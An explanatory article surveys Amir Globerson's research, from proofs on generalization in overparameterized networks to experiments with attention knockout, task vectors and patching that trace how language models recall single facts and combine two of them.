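# Amir Globerson's Studies of Factual Recall and Reasoning in Language Models

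## Amir Globerson's earlier work and how a transformer computes

Amir Globerson is a machine learning researcher at Tel Aviv University and Google. Some of his recent work examines how language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, recall and combine facts. A model can complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", even though it contains no table of companies and owners. What it has learned about Apple is stored somewhere among its billions of numerical weights. Globerson and his coauthors have tried to find out where in the network the answer comes from, and how the network combines two facts when a question needs both. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally.

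### Career and collaborators

Globerson earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and physics from the Hebrew University in 1997 and a doctorate in computational neuroscience there in 2006. According to his Google Research profile, he then held postdoctoral positions at the University of Toronto and MIT, joined the Hebrew University's computer science faculty in 2008 and moved to Tel Aviv University in 2015. He has been a research scientist at Google in Tel Aviv since 2017. He appears to still hold both posts, because his Google profile includes papers from 2026 and his undated Tel Aviv University faculty page describes him as a professor.

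Globerson's research subject has changed more than once. ML Anthology's bibliography, *Globerson, Amir*, starts in 2001 with a paper on the auditory pathway. For roughly a decade from 2006, most entries concern graphical models, which represent the dependencies among many uncertain quantities, and Tommi Jaakkola or Ofer Meshi is often a coauthor. Papers on the theory of neural networks first appear in 2017, mostly written with Alon Brutzkus.

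Globerson's main collaborator on language models is Mor Geva, who worked at Google DeepMind in 2023. Geva, Bastings and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), on which Globerson was last author, examines how a model retrieves a single fact. Roi Cohen led the studies on questioning models and editing their facts. Roee Hendel led the study of task vectors, which are internal states that carry a task shown by examples in a prompt, and Eden Biran led the study of questions that need two facts in sequence. Globerson's public record consists of his research, and first-hand statements by him on AI safety or risk are hard to find.

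### Why a network with too many parameters can still learn

A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it seems to need to fit its training data. Such a network can fit its training examples in many ways, some of which do badly on new examples. Older theory bounded the error on new data by the size of the network or of its weights, but for large networks those bounds are too loose to be useful. In practice, large networks do well on new data anyway. The explanation presumably involves the training procedure, which must somehow find solutions that also work on new data.

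Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues proved that this happens in a case simple enough to analyse in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017). Their network has two layers and $2k$ hidden neurons. Half the neurons have a fixed output weight of $v$ and the other half have $-v$, so training changes only the first layer. Each neuron applies the Leaky ReLU function, $\max\{\alpha z, z\}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one training example at a time and adjusts the weights only if the network gets that example wrong, or right by too small a margin.

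The assumption about the data is strong: a flat boundary separates the two classes, with a gap. Formally, every input $x$ has length at most 1, and some vector $w^*$ satisfies $y\langle w^*, x\rangle \ge 1$ for every input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$. The shorter $w^*$ is, the wider the gap. Under these conditions, and with suitably scaled starting weights, SGD reaches zero training loss after at most

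$$M = \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{\alpha^2} + O\left(\frac{\|w^*\|^2}{\min\{\eta, \sqrt{\eta}\}}\right)$$

updates that change anything, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of each step. The number of neurons appears nowhere in the bound.

The proof adapts a classic argument about the Perceptron, an early linear classifier. Let $W_t$ be the vector of all first-layer weights after $t$ updates, and let $W^*$ be an ideal setting in which every adding neuron copies $w^*$ and every subtracting neuron copies $-w^*$. Each update raises the inner product of $W_t$ and $W^*$ by at least $2k\eta v\alpha$. It raises the squared length of $W_t$ by at most $2\eta + 2k\eta^2v^2$, so the length grows at most like $\sqrt{t}$. The inner product grows at least like $t$ but can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so the updates have to stop. With $v = 1/\sqrt{2k}$, both sides of the inequality carry a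 factor of $\sqrt{2k}$, which cancels, so the bound on the number of updates doesn't depend on the network's width.

The small number of updates also explains why the network does well on new data. Given the starting weights, the final network depends only on the examples that triggered an update, at most $M$ of the $n$ in the training set. The network also classifies the remaining examples correctly, and since they had no influence on its weights, they serve as a test set. This gives a bound on the error of order $M \log n / n$, regardless of the network's width. Overfitting was possible, because once $k$ reaches roughly $n/d$, for inputs with $d$ coordinates, some choice of weights fits almost any set of training points with any labels, but SGD does not arrive at weights that overfit. Brutzkus and colleagues also trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons on images of handwritten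 3s and 5s. All three fitted the 3,000 training images and did well on 1,000 others.

Brutzkus and colleagues acknowledge that a plain linear classifier would also have solved this problem, so the theorem shows that extra neurons do no harm here, not that they help. The proof also depends on the leak, because with $\alpha$ above zero, every neuron shifts in a useful direction at every update. With the ordinary ReLU, $\max\{0, z\}$, a neuron with a negative input does not move, and if every neuron starts out negative on some example, training can leave that example permanently misclassified. For $d$ mutually perpendicular examples, they found that this failure becomes less likely once $k$ is somewhat above $\log_2 d$, so extra neurons do help in the ReLU case, at least with fitting the training set.

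In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) found a problem in which extra neurons also improve results on new data. An input is a row of $d$ pairs, each (1,1), (−1,−1), (1,−1) or (−1,1), and its label is positive if any pair has matching signs. The network applies $2k$ small filters to every pair, passes the results through ReLU and keeps each filter's largest response. Half the filters count towards a positive label and half against it, with fixed weights. Four filters ($k = 2$) are enough to express the rule exactly.

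Suppose every positive training example contains all four kinds of pair, and every negative one contains both kinds of mixed pair. A network can reach zero training error by detecting (1,1) and ignoring (−1,−1), but it will then fail on a new example whose only matching pairs are (−1,−1). Gradient descent learns such an incomplete rule with probability at least about 0.69 when $k = 2$, and learns the full rule with probability above 0.99 when $k \ge 120$.

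The reason is where the filters start. A positive-side filter that initially points closest to (1,1) grows in that direction throughout training, and likewise for (−1,−1). Two random filters can easily both start nearest the same pattern, but among 120, some will almost surely start near each one. Brutzkus and Globerson call this exploration. The filters then bunch around a few directions, which Brutzkus and Globerson call clustering, so the large network's filters vary far less than its size would allow.

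The gap can be large. If 98% of the examples in each class are of the all-inclusive kind, the large network needs only two training examples to get its error below 0.5% with about 95% confidence, while the small one needs at least 129, because it depends on the rare examples that expose an incomplete rule. When the share falls to 70% or less, the theorem no longer guarantees a gap. The two authors also trained a network with 120 filters on handwritten digits, grouped the filters into four clusters and used the cluster centres as the filters of a four-filter network. After its remaining layer was trained, the small network nearly matched the large one, which is decent evidence that something similar happens on real images.

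These theorems do not describe language models. They assume that the mathematician knows the correct rule in advance and that training ends at zero loss. Ordinary text meets neither condition, since many words can follow "I went to the". The loss stays above zero and practically every batch of text changes the weights, so the argument from few updates does not apply. The networks in the theorems also have a single trained layer and no attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate one word to another. Finally, the theorems concern the result of training, whereas the question about Beats Music concerns what a trained network does with a particular input.

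Globerson has since worked on the theory of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. An abstract on his Google Research profile describes a proof that a transformer can count how often tokens occur in a string if the dimension of its internal state grows in proportion to the string's length. It also describes arguments that a transformer with a smaller state probably cannot. Such results concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights. Finding out what an existing model computes takes experiments, which require some knowledge of how transformers work.

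### One prompt through a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that "Beats Music is owned by" becomes five tokens, one per word. (Rarer names break up: the models that Geva and colleagues studied split "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".) The model looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This is the token's hidden state at layer 0. A stack of layers then revises the five hidden states, 48 layers in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used. Writing $x_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the revision is a sum:

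$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the attention sublayer, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head compares the hidden state at the current position with those at the same and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum of the states after multiplying them by a learned matrix. "Music" can therefore receive information from "Beats", but not the reverse, so "Music" is the first position where the full name of the company is available. The last token, "by", can receive information from every token in the prompt.

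The term $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer. For each position separately, this sublayer multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In GPT-2, its input is the hidden state after the attention output has been added. GPT-J, the other model in the study, gives the attention and MLP sublayers the same input. The formula omits some rescaling and constant terms that Geva and colleagues considered inessential to their analysis.

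After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state of "by" into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model recalls the fact correctly, "Apple" gets the highest probability. For that to happen, the attention sublayers must have brought information about Beats Music and about ownership to "by", the last position. In outline, Geva and colleagues found that early MLP sublayers add facts about the company at "Music", that information about the relation reaches "by" next, and that attention then extracts the owner.

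Because each layer only adds to the state, the final state at "by" equals its layer-0 vector plus every $a$ and $m$ added at that position. An experimenter can inspect one of these terms alone, or set it to zero and see whether the model still predicts "Apple". But removing an early term changes the input to every later sublayer, so a drop in the probability of "Apple" measures the direct effect of the removal combined with its effects through later sublayers.

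The formula also doesn't show whether attention or MLP terms matter more for recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports intervention experiments in which early MLP sublayers mattered most in GPT-type models, while attention mattered more in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family. GPT-2 and GPT-J are now old and small, and findings about them need rechecking on each new model family.

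### Reading and moving hidden states

A hidden state is a list of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need a way to tell what it contains. In vocabulary projection, they take a hidden state from the middle of the network, apply the conversion that normally follows the final layer, and see which tokens score highest. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for the state at the end of "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, the top tokens for "Joe Montana" include "NFL" and "quarterback".

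Geva and colleagues warn that the projection only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. The model learned the projection for final-layer states, so it may garble information that an early layer holds in a different form. The absence of "Apple" from a list is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. If "Apple" does appear, later layers may still not use it. The method also returns single tokens, so "Washington" might show up only as "Wash".

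Patching tests more directly whether the model uses information, because it changes the computation. The experimenter replaces one hidden state with another, copied from a different run, layer or position, and lets the model continue. For instance, one could run the Beats Music prompt with the state at "Music" replaced by the state from the end of another company's name. If the answer changes to that company's owner, the copied state carried enough information to determine the answer. In causal tracing, a method from Kevin Meng and colleagues, the experimenter instead corrupts the input tokens and then checks which original hidden states bring back the right answer when restored.

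The evidence from patching is still partial. A hidden state contains much more than the fact of interest, and the patch moves all of it. No ordinary prompt might produce the resulting mixture of old and new states, so the model's response may not reflect its normal behaviour. A patch that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the information may already have moved to another position by that layer. Even when patching a state restores an answer, we can't tell from this which weights supplied the fact. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, which showed that a fact can be changed by editing weights outside the places where localization methods find it.

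## How a model retrieves one fact: experiments that block attention

### Locating a fact and following it

Geva and colleagues started from a puzzle about causal tracing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors, then measured how much restoring each state raised the probability of "Seattle".

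Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored sublayer outputs at that token instead, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They hypothesized that MLP sublayers in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers merely copies the result to the end of the prompt.

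Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict whether editing the fact there will succeed. They used the editing method ROME on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, editing each fact at several layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing or strengthening a fact. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present during a run, whereas an edit only has to override that information, apparently even from a layer that normally contributes little.

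This mismatch led Geva and colleagues to ask how information about the subject and the relation travels to the last position. Only attention can carry it there, so they blocked attention and watched the answer. The weight that position $r$ gives to position $c$ in one attention head is

$$A_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc} + M_{rc}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{rc'} + M_{rc'}}}$$

where $s_{rc}$ is a score from comparing the two hidden states and $M$ is a mask. The mask is normally 0 for the current and earlier positions and $-\infty$ for later ones. Attention knockout sets $M_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ for a chosen pair of positions, in every head of the chosen layers. That weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. Unlike causal tracing, knockout leaves the input intact.

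### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng's team built. Geva and colleagues kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion). They blocked attention from the last position in nine neighbouring layers at a time for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. So in "Beats Music is owned by", the position of "by" first receives information about ownership and later information about Beats Music, mostly from "Music". When GPT-2's last position could attend to the subject's final token but to no other subject token,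 the prediction usually stayed the same. When only an earlier subject token was available, the probability typically fell by 50–100%.

To measure what the hidden state at a subject's last token, such as "Music", contains, Geva and colleagues defined the attributes rate. This is the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens in the state's vocabulary projection that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words and very short fragments. At the subject's last token, the rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50%. It is much lower for the input vectors of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, their average has a rate of 4.1%, and the best single token reaches 19.3%.

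The model must therefore add most of these attributes as it runs, and it seems to do so mainly in the early MLP sublayers. Setting these sublayers' updates to zero for ten consecutive layers cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. For Beats Music, one large component of the MLP update in layer 20 promotes the owner, "Apple", along with "iPod", "iOS" and "Technologies". Since "Music" cannot attend to later tokens, the model adds these to the state without any information about the question.

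The relation needs less processing than the subject before the model can use it. Geva and colleagues patched hidden states from early layers into later attention sublayers. Using early states for the subject greatly reduced the model's ability to extract the answer, but using them for the other tokens did little harm, provided those states had passed through at least one layer. Moving the relation's information to the last position still takes several layers, since blocking attention to the relation tokens at a single layer of GPT-2 made no noticeable difference.

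Finally, attention has to move "Apple" from the position of "Music" to the last position, "by". Geva and colleagues projected each attention update at the last position onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction event whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. At least one such event occurred in 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 and 76.7% for GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP updates. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention rate from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it to 31.5%.

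In these extraction events, attention does more than copy the answer from the subject's state. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average when that state was projected onto the vocabulary, but first in the attention update. The heads' own weights may partly explain this difference. Projecting a head's learned matrix onto the vocabulary shows which output tokens the head promotes for a given input token. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 links "iPod" to "Apple". This is evidence against the view that only MLP sublayers store facts. But the same analysis also found links from "Hiro" to "Japanese", "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish", which look more like rules of thumb about names than facts about particular people.

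### When a correct answer is not a recalled fact

A model that knows nothing about Astrid Lindgren could still guess from her name that she was born in Sweden. Geva and colleagues kept only correct answers, but some of those could still have been guesses. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues re-examined the same 1,209 GPT-2 prompts. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on heuristics like guessing from a name, and that 365 of the prompts concerned facts too obscure for GPT-2 to have memorized.

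They then built separate test sets. The exact-recall set contained correct answers about well-known subjects that stayed stable when they reworded the prompt and could not be inferred from an obvious cue. The heuristics set used invented names, which the model could not have memorized anything about. The guess set contained answers of the right type that changed with the wording, and the generic set contained Wikipedia sentences whose next word was not a fact. The table shows how much the probability of GPT-2's prediction dropped under attention knockout.

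| Prompts | Attention to subject blocked | Attention to other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues' sample | up to 60% | 35–45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

When the test set contains only facts that the model probably knows, the finding about the subject gets stronger and the finding about the relation gets weaker. The original 35–45% looks like an average over recall and guesswork. Word order is unlikely to explain much of the 80% loss. Every prompt in the new sets begins with its subject, and GPT-type models often do worse when they cannot attend to the first token, whatever it is, but the loss was only 7% for the generic sentences, which also began with their subjects.

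Mixed samples cause the same problem for causal tracing. Saynova and colleagues found the usual peak in the middle MLP sublayers only for exact recall. But they could still reproduce the published pattern with a sample in which the model answered two thirds of the prompts by guessing or using heuristics.

### Errors in the measurements

Some of the rise in the attributes rate could come from vocabulary projection becoming more accurate in later layers. Geva and colleagues reply that the rate starts low and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the projection is a good approximation. That is reasonable, though it leaves the middle layers uncertain. The attributes rate is also a loose measure of knowledge. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which are related to him only by region. The knockout results are the most reliable part of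 the study because they don't depend on the projection.

Knockout can also be wrong, either understating or overstating the subject's importance. It understates it when information leaks around the block. Attention in an earlier layer may already have moved the information to "by", or a token such as "owned" may have picked it up and passed it on. Blocking several layers at once reduces the first problem more than the second. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) clearly shows this relaying, though with facts from the prompt instead of the weights. A small Qwen model was given a prompt that included a dog's name, Pepper. Blocking attention from the answer position to "Pepper" removed at most 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and the rest of the information arrived through intermediate tokens.

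Knockout can also overstate the effect because the model depends on the first token. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest effect of blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation fell from about 20% to under 5%. The peaks stayed at the same layers, so the order of the steps is more certain than the percentages.

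### An answer as a sum of weak contributions

Nearly a third of the GPT-2 prompts had no extraction event in attention. MLP updates account for some of these, but in at least a fifth of all prompts, no single attention or MLP update ranked the answer first, even though the model answered correctly. Perhaps in these cases the answer builds up from several updates that each rank something else first.

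Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found sums of this kind in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied 106 handwritten prompts, mostly in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They applied the vocabulary projection to each attention head's output, then split that output into the parts that came from each token.

Some heads attend mostly to the subject and promote the same attributes whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Other heads attend mostly to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as many different countries, almost regardless of the subject. A mixed group does both, and the MLP sublayers at the last position also promote many answers of the right type. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Italy" scores highest because it is promoted both as an attribute of the Colosseum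 and as a country.

The runners-up fit this explanation. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the three highest-scoring tokens were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". Belgium is a country and Paris has the Eiffel Tower, but neither meets both conditions.

Much of the three-step account still holds. The heads that attend to the subject depend on an enriched state, and information about the relation still has to reach the end of the prompt. The disagreement is about how the model selects one attribute. According to Geva and colleagues, the model uses the relation at the last position to pick the owner out of everything stored at "Music". If Beats Music works like the Colosseum, some heads send "Apple" to the last position even when the prompt isn't about the owner, others promote company names in general, and the model answers "Apple" because both groups promote it.

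Attention knockout can't distinguish these two mechanisms, since blocking the relation tokens would make "Apple" less likely under either one. Extraction events can't either, because an attention update already sums over all the heads in a layer. So the additive account refines the first two steps and contradicts the third, though only partly, because some subject heads attend to the subject more or less strongly depending on the relation, and selection may therefore still occur. Chughtai and colleagues also did not measure how much each mechanism contributes, and they concede that their boundaries between head types are somewhat arbitrary. They did find the same types in GPT-2 and GPT-J, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement.

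### Recall in newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* covers 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It focuses on the subject's last token, so its finding about attention in Qwen-based models concerns the enrichment step, not the later extraction of the answer. In those models, restoring early attention outputs after corrupting the subject recovered much of the answer's probability. Zeroing the outputs of early attention sublayers also removed many subject-related tokens from the model's top 50.

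A third test in the same study suggests instead that MLP sublayers matter more than attention. The researchers restored a hidden state but kept one kind of sublayer corrupted at the layer where that sublayer's effect was most concentrated. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the benefit of restoration by 83.55% for MLP sublayers and by only 8.25% for attention. They argue that information can bypass a corrupted attention sublayer, so the test underestimates attention's role. That may be right, but it is safer to conclude that Qwen models need both kinds of sublayer for enrichment than that attention has replaced the MLPs.

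The models do not divide strictly by family, since a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also relied on early attention. The Qwen pattern persisted with one-token subjects, so early attention does not seem to serve only to assemble names that span several tokens. The number of heads, the width of the MLP sublayers and the size of the vocabulary did not explain the pattern either.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied enrichment more closely in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two newer models. They froze the subject's state at a given layer, so that all later layers received the same vector, and looked for the earliest layer where they could do this and the model still answered correctly. On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. This result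 supports early enrichment and doesn't rely on vocabulary projection.

They then searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject. At all other layers, they substituted states from a different subject, such as Bill Gates for Angela Merkel. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. When they let the search continue past the point where enrichment normally ends, they found a second, deeper route for about 80% of facts.

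Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the editing puzzle. If a fact emerges over several stages, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary stage, regardless of where tracing finds the strongest effect. The second routes also make it plausible that many layers can supply the same fact, although nobody knows whether the models use those routes in ordinary runs.

The same experiments show that enrichment and extraction overlap. In 44.5% of cases for Llama and 56% for Qwen, the fully enriched state was not enough to produce the answer when all the earlier states came from a different subject. Later positions apparently also draw information from the subject while enrichment is still going on.

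Popovič and Färber (2026) also found support for the relation step in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They trained linear classifiers to identify the relation from what each attention head adds just before the answer. The classifiers chose among five relations with about 90% accuracy in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifiers received only what the heads had read from the last token of the first name in the sentence, usually the subject. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from other tokens, as Geva and colleagues' account requires, though a classifier can also detect information that the model never uses.

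All of these models are small by current standards, and some newer designs rule out attention knockout. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, contains blocks that fold all past tokens into a single running state. As *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* points out, those blocks have no separate connection between two tokens to cut.

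## Task vectors and two-hop queries: experiments that move hidden states

Attention knockout shows which connections between tokens a model depends on, but not what information passes along them. Globerson and his coauthors turned to patching to find out what hidden states carry, both in prompts that teach a task by example and in questions that require two facts in sequence.

### A task held in a single vector

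A language model that receives "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" can continue with "Yellow". The prompt never states the task and the model's weights don't change, so the model has to pick up the task from the two examples as it processes them. This is in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether it happens in two separable stages, with the model first condensing the examples into one vector and then applying that vector to the query. They wrote this as

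$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $T$ is the transformer, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query, "Corn". The early layers carry out $\mathcal{A}$, which turns the examples into a task vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$. The later layers carry out $f$, which produces the answer from $x$ and $\theta$ without using the examples again. The formula is modeled on the theory of ordinary training, where a learning algorithm turns data into parameters and the parameters define a function. In the overparameterized networks that Globerson studied earlier, those parameters were weights, whereas a task vector is a hidden state that exists only while the model processes the prompt.

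The transformer architecture does not guarantee this split. Attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query, so a model could instead compare "Corn" with "Apple" and "Lime" and adapt the answer given for the closest match.

Hendel and colleagues separated the stages with two runs. In the first, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and recorded the hidden state of the final arrow after layer $L$. This state could contain no information about corn. In the second, they used only "Corn →" as the prompt and replaced the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the recorded state. The remaining layers had the query and the recorded state but no examples, so a correct answer of "Yellow" would mean that the recorded state encoded the task.

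They tried this on 18 tasks, such as giving the next letter, translating a French word, forming a plural and naming a country's capital. The seven models came from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families and had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With $L$ chosen on separate data, the patched models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a patch, accuracy was 10–20%.

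In a normal run, however, the examples stay available, and the later layers might use them instead of the vector. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of a different task. When the examples were of the next-letter task and the vector was for capital letters, the model gave the right capital letter 77% of the time. It gave the answer that matched the vector 78% of the time when the vector was for "first item of the list" and the examples were of "last item", and 95% of the time when the vector was for "-ing" forms and the examples were of the past tense. This is good evidence that the output depends mainly on the vector in ordinary runs too, at least for tasks like these.

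What the vector contains is less clear. For the capital-city task in LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens in the vector's vocabulary projection include "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". The vector may therefore carry a set of likely answers along with the rule. That would fit Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of recall. Under that account, the patched vector would promote capitals in general, and the country in the query would single one out.

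All 18 tasks have one-token answers and need little or no reasoning. Hendel and colleagues expect that harder tasks may need more than one vector. They did not explain how the early layers compute the vector or how the later layers use it. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of inserting a dummy, but got poor results. Perhaps the arrow's state forms properly only when a query comes before it, as one always does in ordinary text of this kind.

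### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

Naming a country's capital requires one fact, but completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two: that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. The prompt does not mention Lennon, the bridge entity that connects these facts. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" immediately might have identified Lennon in its hidden states, which would be latent reasoning. It might instead have relied on a direct association between her name and the song's title, learned from training text in which they often appear together.

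In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a study with Globerson as last author, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 queries of this form from the database Wikidata and tried to remove those a model could answer by guessing. They gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the query if either one produced "Yoko Ono". This left 70,000 to 74,000 queries per model. The filter removes queries that a model can guess from a famous name or a strong association between the song and the answer, but it can't detect when a model has memorized the combined fact from a sentence stating it outright.

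The six models were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Pythia (6.9 and 12 billion). For each model, Biran and colleagues sampled between 172 and 656 queries that it answered correctly and between 202 and 595 that it got wrong. For every query it got wrong, the model answered correctly when asked for each fact separately.

To find Lennon in the hidden states, they used Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to describe a state in words. Their prompt listed names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ended with a bare "x". They replaced the state of "x" with the state of "Imagine" from the original query and generated a continuation. If the continuation was about John Lennon, they counted him as present in the state. Patchscopes often found the bridge entity in early layers where it was not yet among the top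 tokens of the vocabulary projection.

In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 8 on average, at the position corresponding to "Imagine". Both relations come before that position in the prompt, so the information needed is already available there, whereas in "Beats Music is owned by" the relation comes after "Music". In the middle layers, information then moved to the last position, "is". Biran and colleagues detected this transfer by attention knockout, vocabulary projection or Patchscopes in 78–97% of correct answers, depending on the model. The final answer became readable at "is" around layer 17. All six models showed the same order, although in Llama 3 70B the average gap between the bridge entity and the final answer was less than four of the 80 layers.

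The exact layers are less reliable than the order. For each layer they examined, Biran and colleagues inserted the state at every possible layer of the descriptive prompt, sampled three continuations each time and counted one correct continuation as a success. In a 32-layer model, this gives each state about 96 chances. A state inserted at an early layer also passes through almost the whole network again, and the model might work out the performer of "Imagine" only during this second pass. The state at layer 8 therefore contains enough information to recover Lennon, but the model may not identify him until a later layer in the original run.

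When the six models answered correctly, the predicted token ranked first in MLP updates at the last position more often than in attention updates. This was true of every model. Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for single facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The second hop may therefore differ from single-fact recall, though the difference in models could also explain the result.

The step-by-step picture also seems to weaken with longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions they saw the same order as Biran and colleagues. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity was readable at the subject, at layer 5.6, which a strict sequence cannot produce. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers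 at the last position recall likely answers from the question's overall wording, and that later attention sublayers select among them.

### Whether failures come from hopping too late

Early layers supply most of what a model recalls about a subject. If the model identifies Lennon only after those layers, the remaining ones may not contain the fact about his marriage. Biran and colleagues proposed this as the reason a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them.

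They tested it with back-patching. They took the hidden state of "Imagine" or "is" from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. The early layers then processed a state that already contained the result of the first hop. For 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position, some combination of source and target layer produced the right answer.

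A failure counts as rescued in that figure if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, and the right answer was probably a close runner-up in many of the failures, so some rescues must be luck. The 100% success rate on queries that the models had already answered correctly has the same weakness, because it shows only that at least one pair left the answer intact.

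A proper control would run the same search with states that contain no progress on the question, such as states from an unrelated query. If those corrected nearly as many failures, back-patching would show only that small disturbances can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A second check would choose one pair of layers using half of the queries and test it on the other half. The main text of the study reports neither check. However, in Llama 2 13B, most of the successful patches at the last position moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one, as the explanation predicts.

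The study's timing data fit the explanation less well. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable, and the share of failures that back-patching corrected at the same position.

| Model | Layer, correct answers | Layer, failures | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
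| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

In two models the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in failures than in successes. One of them, Pythia 6.9B, has the highest rescue rate, while Llama 3 8B has the longest delay and the second-lowest rate. If lateness caused the failures and back-patching corrected it, one would expect models with longer delays to have higher rescue rates.

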